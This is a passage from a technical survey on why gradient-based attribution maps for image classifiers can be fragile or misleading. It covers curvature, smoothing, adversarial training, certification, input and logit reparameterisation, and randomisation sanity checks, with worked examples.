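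These results do not transfer directly to attribution attacks. The typical pair in the proof is two unrelated inputs, whereas an attacker compares two images that look the same and probably activate mostly the same units. The same calculation still shows how small differences compound. If 95 per cent of the active units in each layer stay active, the correlation after 20 layers is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The proof also covers only untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering but leave the details as an open problem. Skip connections are evidently not enough to prevent fragility, since random changes also disrupted the maps of ResNet-50, which has them.

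### Surfaces of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues altered an image so that its attribution map looked like another image's, while the model's output stayed almost constant. They explain this result by geometry. The images with the same output for the predicted class form a surface in the space of possible images, as points of equal height form a contour line on a hiking map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if it changes direction as an image moves along the surface, the surface must be curved.

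On a circle of radius $r$, moving a distance $s$ turns the perpendicular by an angle of $s/r$, so the curvature $1/r$ is the amount of turning per unit of distance. A surface in many dimensions has many such curvatures, one for each principal direction. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a softplus network whose gradient does not come too close to zero,

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(x, x')$$

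Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, and $d(x,x')$ is the shortest distance between the two images along the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. Because $h$ has a fixed length, the theorem does not cover changes in the map's overall brightness. It therefore gives the right answer for the one-unit model, whose surfaces are flat and whose normalised map cannot change.

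The distance that matters here is measured along the surface. If the surface is crumpled, this distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, even between images that look alike. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it guarantees steady maps when the curvature is low but does not prove that high curvature makes them unsteady. The bound becomes infinite for ReLU, which is the limit of very large $\beta$.

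One possible remedy is to lower $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus whose $\beta$ is around one when computing the map, but keep the original network for predictions. On a manipulated image, lowering $\beta$ restored the original map for all six attribution methods they tried. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but this was much less effective than attacking the unsmoothed map.

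SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well as softplus smoothing did, and the two methods are closely related. The slope of a ReLU is a step from 0 to 1. Averaging that step over many noisy inputs turns it into an S-shaped curve, which is the slope of a softplus. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the match is exact for a network with a single layer and a particular bell-shaped noise. For deeper networks, they only observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps. Softplus smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

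In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) showed that, for any network, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the function that the network computes. They proved that this gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance, where $F$ is the largest absolute value the score can take and $\sigma$ is the noise level. This bound is very loose. If the score is a probability, $F = 1$, and with $\sigma = 0.15$ the bound allows a change of 89 per unit of distance. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 12. The blurred gradient can never be longer than about 5, so the bound places no further limit on how much it can change over that distance. The evidence that SmoothGrad helps comes from experiments. On 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues found that SmoothGrad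 and a variant with uniform noise withstood attacks better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients on most measures.

Both kinds of smoothing stabilise only the map. The network that makes the predictions keeps all its kinks, while the map describes a smoother function. This matters less the more closely that function matches the network, but the match can be very poor. In an experiment described earlier, a trained network did no better than guessing after its ReLUs were replaced with a smoother activation function.

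*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points to a possible reason. ReLU maps zero to zero, but softplus maps it to a positive number, and the error grows with each layer. With $\beta = 1$, passing zero through $n$ softplus functions in a row gives $\log(n+1)$, which is about 3 after 20 layers. The paper's remedy is a corrected softplus whose $\beta$ the network learns, with a penalty for large values. This makes the network itself smoother, but requires training it that way from the start.

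### Training a less sensitive network

The best-known way to make a network less sensitive is adversarial training, which aims to protect the label rather than the map. Networks trained in this way also tend to have gradient maps in which the main object is clearly visible. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why, starting from a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The shortest way to change its label is to move the image straight along $w$ until the sum reaches zero, which takes a distance of

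$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For images of a given length, the classifier is therefore most robust when its gradient points in the same direction as the image, and then the map looks like the image. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression, with the network's gradient in place of $w$, the alignment.

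In a real network, bias terms and curvature weaken the connection between robustness and alignment. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet with penalties of different strengths on the size of the loss gradient. The networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. Within a single network, though, they found no correlation between an image's robustness and its alignment. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation was strong. They attribute the difference to the ImageNet networks being much less linear, and found signs that the penalty made those networks more linear.

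If that is right, it should also make the maps steadier, because a linear function has no curvature. But alignment measures only how much a map resembles its image, and a small gradient doesn't guarantee a steady map. Two short gradients can't be far apart in absolute terms, but they can point in quite different directions, and their maps would then look quite different after normalisation. The direct evidence described earlier is mixed. Adversarial training steadied integrated gradients on flower photographs but not the plain gradient on ImageNet.

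Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional architectures on ImageNet. With adversarial training, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76 to 56 per cent, and the other four lost between 11 and 21 percentage points. Gradient-based maps located the main object significantly better in the adversarially trained networks, but maps from late layers and maps made by altering parts of the image showed no significant improvement.

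Faithfulness is harder to compare across networks than localisation. Nourelahi and colleagues found that the adversarially trained networks always scored better on deletion and the ordinary ones always scored better on insertion. The adversarially trained networks are less confident, which lowers the area under both curves regardless of the map. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary and adversarial images, a method called AdvProp, offered a compromise. It kept accuracy at 77 per cent and gave localisation scores between those of the ordinary and adversarially trained versions.

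Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the connection in reverse. They trained networks to have small gradients that match clear maps, which they made by applying SmoothGrad to an adversarially trained network. As a control, they trained another network to match the same maps with the pixels shuffled. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for unaltered images and under two attacks that try to change the predicted label. The first attack limits the total length of the change to 80/255, and the second, which is stronger, limits the change in each colour value to 8/255.

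| Training | Unaltered images | Length up to 80/255 | Each value up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Matching shuffled maps | 85.7 | 58.2 | 1.9 |
| Matching clear maps | 85.7 | 63.7 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial | 90.3 | 75.1 | 25.4 |

Shuffled maps still gave most of the gain against the first attack, which Noack and colleagues attribute to the smaller gradients. The content of the maps made a large difference against the second attack. They acknowledge that the method is impractical as a defence, since it needs a robust network to supply the maps. It also reduced accuracy more than adversarial training did and gave less protection.

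Other methods penalise curvature directly. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest limiting the size of each layer's weights, based on a bound that multiplies a curvature term for every layer. The bound cannot be correct as stated, because a single linear layer, which has no curvature, would make the whole product zero even though the network's gradient can still change. The curvatures of the layers add up instead, each multiplied by the slopes of the layers around it. Smaller weights reduce those slopes, so the suggestion may still be sound.

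Wang and colleagues add the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian to the training loss. Each eigenvalue measures the curvature along one principal direction. The logits of a ReLU network have a Hessian of zero, so the penalty uses the Hessian of the loss, which is curved because it includes softmax. This makes the penalty quick to compute, but it does not measure the jumps in the gradient at the ReLU corners. It mainly encourages smaller logit gradients and more decisive predictions.

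Even so, on 500 CIFAR-10 images the penalty made all the tested maps steadier on nearly every measure, about as much as adversarial training did, without a significant loss of accuracy. Another method, which trains for stable integrated gradients, worked best but greatly reduced accuracy and lengthened training. All these methods change the network itself, so anyone who retrained an existing network in order to explain it would be explaining a different one.

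### Certificates for single pixels

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* derives its guarantees from noisy copies of the image. The method makes 100 copies, with a noise level of $\sigma = 0.15$, and computes an attribution map for each. In every map it marks the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. It certifies a pixel if the pixel would get the same mark in more than a fraction $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies, as judged from the sample of 100, and otherwise abstains. The mark of a certified pixel then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

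$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is $R = 0.15 \times 0.67 = 0.10$. The guarantee works because moving the image by a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a majority of three quarters cannot fall below one half. Since the method estimates the majority from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence rather than certainty.

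If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius is about 1/120 the size of the largest change in the trailer-truck attack. A change of this size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The certificates therefore do not cover the attacks that first showed fragility.

Even within this small radius, most pixel maps fail certification. The paper tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images with five networks. On ResNet-18, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, input times gradient and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels at the input layer. Two methods did much better. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the effects on the output, had the largest certified share. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers by fixed redistribution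 rules, had the second largest. Raising $\tau$ to 0.95 widens the radius to 0.25, but with only 100 noisy copies the certified share dropped to zero for every method.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each certificate needs 100 maps, and RISE uses 6,000 random masks per map, so certifying one of its maps takes 600,000 runs of the network. The certificate also covers only the smoothed, two-valued map. The network is unchanged, so its gradient can still jump.

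A large certified share doesn't make a map informative, either. In the paper, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had some of the highest certified shares when computed at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 instead of at the input. But their maps were nearly constant grid patterns that located the right object no better than chance.

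## Maps that differ between models with identical predictions

If two networks give identical predictions for every possible image but different attribution maps for the same image, a difference in sensitivity cannot explain the different maps. It could explain why a map changes under attack, because the attack changes the image and may change the network's sensitivity with it.

### A constant added to every image

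Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built such a pair by changing only how numbers encode a picture. Their first network takes grey values from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second takes the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every value, so black is −1 and white is 0. If $m$ is the shift, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of a unit in the first layer, a new bias of $b - w \cdot m$ absorbs the shift:

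$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the two networks have the same outputs. They also have the same weights and gradients.

In the three-pixel model $S = 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 + 0.5$, raising the bias to 4.5 compensates for an input shift of −1, so the logit is 0.2 in both encodings.

| Pixel | Value, 0 to 1 | Value, −1 to 0 | Gradient in both | Input times gradient, 0 to 1 | Input times gradient, −1 to 0 |
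|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 3 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Input times gradient ranks pixel 2 first by absolute size in one encoding and last in the other. The black pixel, which scored zero in the first encoding, ranks second in the other.

Kindermans and colleagues call a method input invariant if its map stays the same under such a change. They tested several methods on MNIST digits, using a three-layer fully connected network that reached 98.3 per cent accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, while input times gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation failed. Integrated gradients failed when the reference was an image of zeros but passed when it was the darkest value in the data. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with whichever method it averaged.

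A less uniform shift did more damage. Kindermans and colleagues chose a drawing of a cat, $\hat{s}$, as the map they wanted for one digit $x$, and computed the shift that would produce it, dividing pixel by pixel:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla S(x)} - x$$

Multiplying $x + m$ by the gradient gives exactly $\hat{s}$. The shift was limited to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat then appeared in the maps from input times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either reference. Among the methods that divide the output among the pixels, only PatternAttribution was unaffected. It estimates from the training data how the inputs vary together with each unit's output, and adding a constant doesn't change that relationship.

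The cat example relies on the network being fully connected. In a convolutional layer, each filter uses the same bias at every position. That bias can cancel a uniform shift, provided any padding around the image shifts too, but not a drawing of a cat, which shifts different pixels by different amounts. Subtracting the cat would require an extra layer in front of the network. The uniform shift is more realistic, since rescaling or centring pixel values is a routine step before training.

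### Which image is the reference

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the test is unfair because it shifts the images but leaves the reference at zero. The shift changes the darkest value in the data, so Tan argues that the zero reference should be shifted by the same amount. With a uniform shift, this restored the original map.

The formula for integrated gradients supports the reply. If the reference and the image both move by $m$, the distance between them is unchanged. The second network's gradient at each shifted point equals the first network's gradient at the original point, so the integral is unchanged too. This holds for any constant shift, including one shaped like a cat. Tan reports that the reply fails for a cross-shaped shift, but that contradicts the formula if the new biases absorb the shift exactly. The paper's supporting argument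 covers only references with the same value in every pixel, so it does not apply to a reference shifted by a cross.

The reply also shows what went wrong in the original test, where zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. One map explains how the digit differs from a black image and the other how it differs from a white one, so they need not agree. The reference should therefore be defined as a particular image rather than a fixed pixel value. The average training image, which Ghorbani and colleagues used, shifts with the data and would pass the test for every constant shift.

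This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves open which reference image to use. Kindermans and colleagues also show maps from VGG-16 that diverge when only the reference changes. Tan proposes the image that makes the network's probabilities as equal as possible, arguing that it carries the least information for the network. On MNIST with a fully connected network, this reference scored 0.32 in Tan's removal test, against about 0.27 for the best of the usual references. But the test replaces removed pixels with that same image, which favours it. On CIFAR-10, references made of random noise did slightly better. Many images might make the probabilities nearly equal, so Tan's rule may not pick out a single reference.

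Maps computed at a later layer pass the constant-shift test automatically, because the first layer has already cancelled the shift. But they can still depend on the arbitrary scaling of weights inside the network. If the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit double and its outgoing weights halve, the output stays the same, but the gradient with respect to that unit's activation halves. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, applied similar rescalings to ELECTRA, a network for classifying text. The rescalings changed which components had the smallest weight gradients, and so which ones a pruning program removed. After pruning, two copies that had made identical predictions reached 51 and 95 per cent accuracy. Multiplying each activation by its gradient avoids this particular problem, because the activation doubles when the gradient halves.

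### Adding the same function to every logit

The plain gradient passed the constant-shift test. As Kim notes, gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function a network computes, not on its weights. Two networks with the same logits for every image must therefore have the same logit gradients, but these gradients can be very different if only the networks' probabilities match.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove this in two steps. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. The softmax formula then has a factor $e^g$ above and below the line, which cancels:

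$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{S_c}}{e^g \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

The gradient of each logit, however, becomes

$$\nabla (S_c + g) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

The resulting map can show almost any pattern. Setting $g = -S_c$ makes the logit of class $c$ zero for every image, so its gradient map is blank although the network classifies as well as before. Setting $g = T \cdot x - S_c$ makes the map $T$ for every image, and $T$ could be a drawing of a cat. Only the difference between the maps of two classes stays fixed, because $g$ adds the same pattern to both.

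Suppose the three-pixel model has a second class with the logit $S_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.9$. For the example image, the two logits are 0.2 and −0.8, and the first class has a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the first logit is (3, −1, 2), which ranks pixel 3 second. But pixel 3 raises both logits equally, so it does not affect the probabilities. The difference between the logits has the gradient (2, −2, 0). Adding $10x_3$ to both logits changes the gradient of the first logit to (3, −1, 12) but does not change the gradient of the difference.

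Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged for every image, because softmax gives the same output when the same number is added to every logit. In the few examples they show, Grad-CAM computed from the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. Grad-CAM computed from the probabilities didn't change. Grad-CAM uses a late layer, so basing explanations on layers instead of pixels doesn't prevent this problem.

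Such pairs of networks also arise without intent to deceive. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) removes the shared part of the logits as a step in compressing a network's output layer. The predictions stay the same unless the network applies a non-linear function to its logits before softmax.

In an ordinary image classifier, the part shared by all the logits is probably small. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the last layer's weights over all classes at its random starting value, which is close to zero with 1,000 classes. The softmax argument therefore proves that a logit map need not reflect the decision, but it doesn't prove that most published maps are wrong.

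### What a logit gradient describes

If logit gradients can have almost any pattern, it is puzzling that they often show the outline of the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they describe how typical an image is of its class. The logits can define a probability for each combination of an image and a class:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. From this formula, the probability of a class given the image is the usual softmax. Adding $g$ to the logits changes how likely each image is, but not how likely each class is once the image is known. If all classes are equally common, the logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of class $c$. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that maps look sensible when this implicit model of images resembles the real distribution of images.

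They tested the idea by training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained it in four ways, including with score matching, which pushes the implicit model towards the real distribution, with anti-score-matching, which pushes it away, and with a penalty on large gradients. They judged each implicit model by changing random inputs to raise a chosen logit, then checking whether a separately trained classifier recognised the class.

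| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |

They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. The most accuracy remained with the maps from score matching and the gradient penalty, and the least with those from anti-score-matching. The order was similar when they used all four sets of maps to explain the ordinary network. The maps from score matching and the gradient penalty identified that network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

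That last result fits the view that a good-looking map may reflect the images more than the network. The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker. The gradient penalty, which doesn't target the distribution of images, produced the most recognisable images, so smoothness could explain much of the improvement. The ordinary network also assigned noisy images a higher likelihood than real ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its gradients look structured because it models images well.

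### Gradients of probabilities and of logit differences

The gradient of the probability avoids the softmax problem completely. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla P_c = P_c (1 - P_c) \Big( \nabla S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla S_k \Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1, so a shared $\nabla g$ cancels inside the brackets. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang interpret the bracket as a contrast between the chosen class and its rivals, with the most probable rivals counting most. In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.22 for that species and 0.73 for the northern fulmar. Grad-CAM on the logits highlighted the bird for both species. Blurring the regions that the albatross map scored as negative should have raised the albatross probability, but it reduced it to below 0.05. Blurring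 the regions that the contrastive map scored as negative raised it to 0.84. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirmed the benefit and extended the method to vision transformers.

The drawback of explaining the probability is the factor $P_c(1 - P_c)$, which is almost zero when the network is very confident. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) includes an image of an axolotl that a network recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the logit, but not when applied to the probability. In exact arithmetic, rescaling the map would recover the pattern, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds such a probability to exactly 1, so the factor becomes zero. To solve this, Cai explains the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. Because this sum includes the logit, it again depends on the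 shared function $g$.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, suggest the logarithm of the probability by itself. It is unaffected by $g$, but its gradient still contains the factor $1 - P_c$. The log-odds work better:

$$\log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = S_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{S_k}$$

Their gradient is exactly the bracket in the formula for $\nabla P_c$, without the factor that vanishes.

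*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compares this quantity with two simpler ones, the chosen logit minus the mean of the others and the chosen logit minus the largest of the others. All three cancel $g$, but they compare the chosen class with the others in different ways. For the albatross, subtracting the largest other logit gives a comparison with the fulmar alone, while subtracting the mean counts every other species equally. On ordinary ImageNet networks, the version with the mean reproduced Grad-CAM's maps, as one would expect if the shared part of the logits is small.

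Piland and colleagues also retrained networks to highlight the edges of every image while keeping their accuracy, and report that the mean version resisted this much better than Grad-CAM. The algebra doesn't guarantee such resistance, because two equally accurate networks can have different probabilities, and their logit differences can then have different gradients.

Two models' maps can also differ greatly when their probabilities differ only slightly. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapidly oscillating term to the training loss. For one pixel, the term is $\epsilon \sin(m x_i)$, where $m$ now sets the frequency. It changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but the derivative by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the change in the loss is negligible, but the derivative can change by 10. Using probabilities or logit differences therefore removes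 the effect of a function shared by all the logits, but the maps can still change greatly if the network's output varies rapidly.

People often explain whichever output their software uses by default. Wang and Wang found that popular software applies integrated gradients to logits because PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax step. Neither output worked better for every method in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024). Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, methods like integrated gradients did better with logits, and results for gradient methods varied.

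### Telling the faults apart

An unexpected change in a map can come from an unstable network, from an arbitrary convention in the method, or from explaining the wrong output. The two-class, three-pixel model shows the second and third causes without the first. It is linear, so attacking the input cannot change its gradients. Its input-times-gradient map still depends on whether black is encoded as 0 or −1, and its logit gradient gives a high score to a pixel that has no effect on the decision.

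Each fault needs a separate fix. Training a smoother network makes the gradient more stable, but someone still has to choose a reference image for integrated gradients. Specifying that image makes clear what the method compares the input with, but if the method explains a logit, the map still includes any function that all the logits share. Explaining the log-odds instead removes that function, but an attack could still make the trailer truck's map highlight the cloud.

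## Why attribution maps resemble edge maps

Many attribution maps look convincing because they trace the outline of the object. An edge detector does the same without a network or any training data. It marks where brightness changes sharply, for example by subtracting neighboring pixel values. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with attribution maps for the network Inception v3 and found some of them strikingly similar. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird in a photo will take an outline of the bird as confirmation, even if the outline would have appeared regardless of what the network had learned.

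### Maps of randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways. First, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed the map for the same image. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output layer back towards the input, and also randomised individual layers separately. They repeated the test on small networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

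Randomizing the network's weights changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but not the maps from guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided backpropagation map. For one X-ray from a bone-age competition, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a trained network and one with entirely random weights.

The result for integrated gradients and input times gradient depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. When Adebayo and colleagues compared absolute values, the maps stayed similar to the originals, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

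The second test used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. These networks reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many scores changed sign in the maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient, but the digit remained easy to see.

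An earlier note, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the similarity came from ignoring the signs of the scores and, for integrated gradients, from counting pixels whose score is zero because they match the reference image. After correcting for both, they found no correlation between the maps of the random and the trained network. Integrated gradients therefore does depend on the weights, but a heatmap of absolute values, a common way to draw the scores, hides most of that dependence.

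### How multiplication copies the image

Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which copies the image into the map. Suppose six pixels in a row cross a white pen stroke on a black background, and two networks have unrelated gradients at those pixels.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient, network A | Gradient, network B | Product, network A | Product, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
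| 1 | 0.01 | 3 | −2 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −1 | 4 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −2 | 1 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.01 |

Ranking the pixels by the absolute size of their gradients gives nearly opposite orders for the two networks, with a rank correlation of −0.77. When the gradients are multiplied by the pixel values, the correlation between the absolute products is 0.66, and both networks' maps highlight pixels 3 and 4, where the stroke is. With the signs kept, the correlation between the products is −0.09. Adebayo and colleagues saw this pattern in the randomised networks. They also multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, and found that the structure of the image dominated the product, especially in images with many black pixels.

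Integrated gradients with a black reference also multiplies by the pixel values, so it has the same effect. It copies the image's brightness into the map, so an outline appears wherever a bright object meets a dark background.

### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image, so its resemblance to the image must have another cause. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced the method to show which patterns activate a network's higher layers. It works like the ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs. Write $z$ for the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ for the derivative that arrives from the layer above. The ordinary gradient passes $R$ down if $z$ is positive. Deconvolution, an older method, passes it down if $R$ itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

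$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

| Unit | $z$ | $R$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Unit 3 is active, and raising its activation would lower the class logit. Guided backpropagation sets this negative gradient to zero, so the resulting map is no longer the derivative of the logit.

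Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a random network this rule approximately reproduces the image. Their network applies $N$ filters to every small patch of the image, followed by a ReLU and one layer of weights leading to the logits. All weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. For a patch $y$, with filters $w_i$ and weights $V_i$ from each filter's unit to the logit, guided backpropagation computes

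$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0] \;\approx\; \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The condition $w_i \cdot y > 0$ keeps only the filters that point to the same side as the patch. Their components at right angles to the patch are as often negative as positive and cancel, so their average points along the patch. The factor $\max(V_i, 0)$ is positive on average, so the weighted sum still points along the patch. The plain gradient uses $V_i$ instead, which averages to zero and leaves only noise. Deconvolution uses all the filters, which average to zero, so it also gives noise unless the network has max-pooling, which tends to select the positive responses.

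Putting the patches back together gives roughly the original image, whichever class is being explained. Nie and colleagues get exactly the original image by assuming that all patches have the same length $\|y\|$. Without that assumption, the formula divides each patch by its own length. If black is zero, flat dark and bright areas then get the same values, and only contrasts within a patch stand out. The map of a random network should therefore resemble an edge map even more than the theorem suggests.

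Small patches are essential because the number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced a photograph of a cat better than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

The proof does not cover trained networks. For these, Nie and colleagues argue that the first layer responds mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more. In their examples, the map from a random VGG-16 reproduced every fine detail of the image, while the map from the trained one left out much of the background. The map therefore depends on the weights of the convolutional layers more than the tests by Adebayo and colleagues suggest. But it barely changed when the fully connected layers that follow were left random, even though those layers determine which class the network predicts.

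Two further experiments support this. For 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes and found that gradient maps differed far more than guided backpropagation maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. This stability is not a strength, because the map stayed the same while the decision changed. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the stability also fails when an attack targets the map itself.

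### Edges from a single convolutional layer

The plain gradient passed both randomisation tests, but a convolution can put edges into it as well. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and an output that adds up the whole feature map:

$$S = \sum_{p} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_p\big), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

Here $p$ is a position in the image, $d$ runs over the filter's nine offsets from its centre, and $a$ is 1 where a unit is on and 0 where it is off. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. In a flat region all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some of them switch state, so the gradient changes.

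A one-dimensional version shows the effect. Take the filter (2, −3, 2) and a row in which four pixels of value 0.2 are followed by four of value 0.9, with the flat areas continuing at both ends. The unit centred on the first bright pixel receives 2 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 = −0.5, so it is off. All the others are on. The gradients of the eight pixels are

$$1,\; 1,\; 1,\; -1,\; 4,\; -1,\; 1,\; 1$$

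The dark and bright areas get the same score, and only the border stands out, although nobody trained this filter to find borders.

In the random network of Nie and colleagues, by contrast, the gradient was noise because each position had its own random weight above the filter, which scrambled the edges. In the example, every position counts equally towards the output. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that their analysis may extend to stacked layers, but do not show it.

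### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can also stay the same after randomisation because it was correct both before and after. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it because it determines the label. In this case, agreement between the two maps is not evidence for or against the method.

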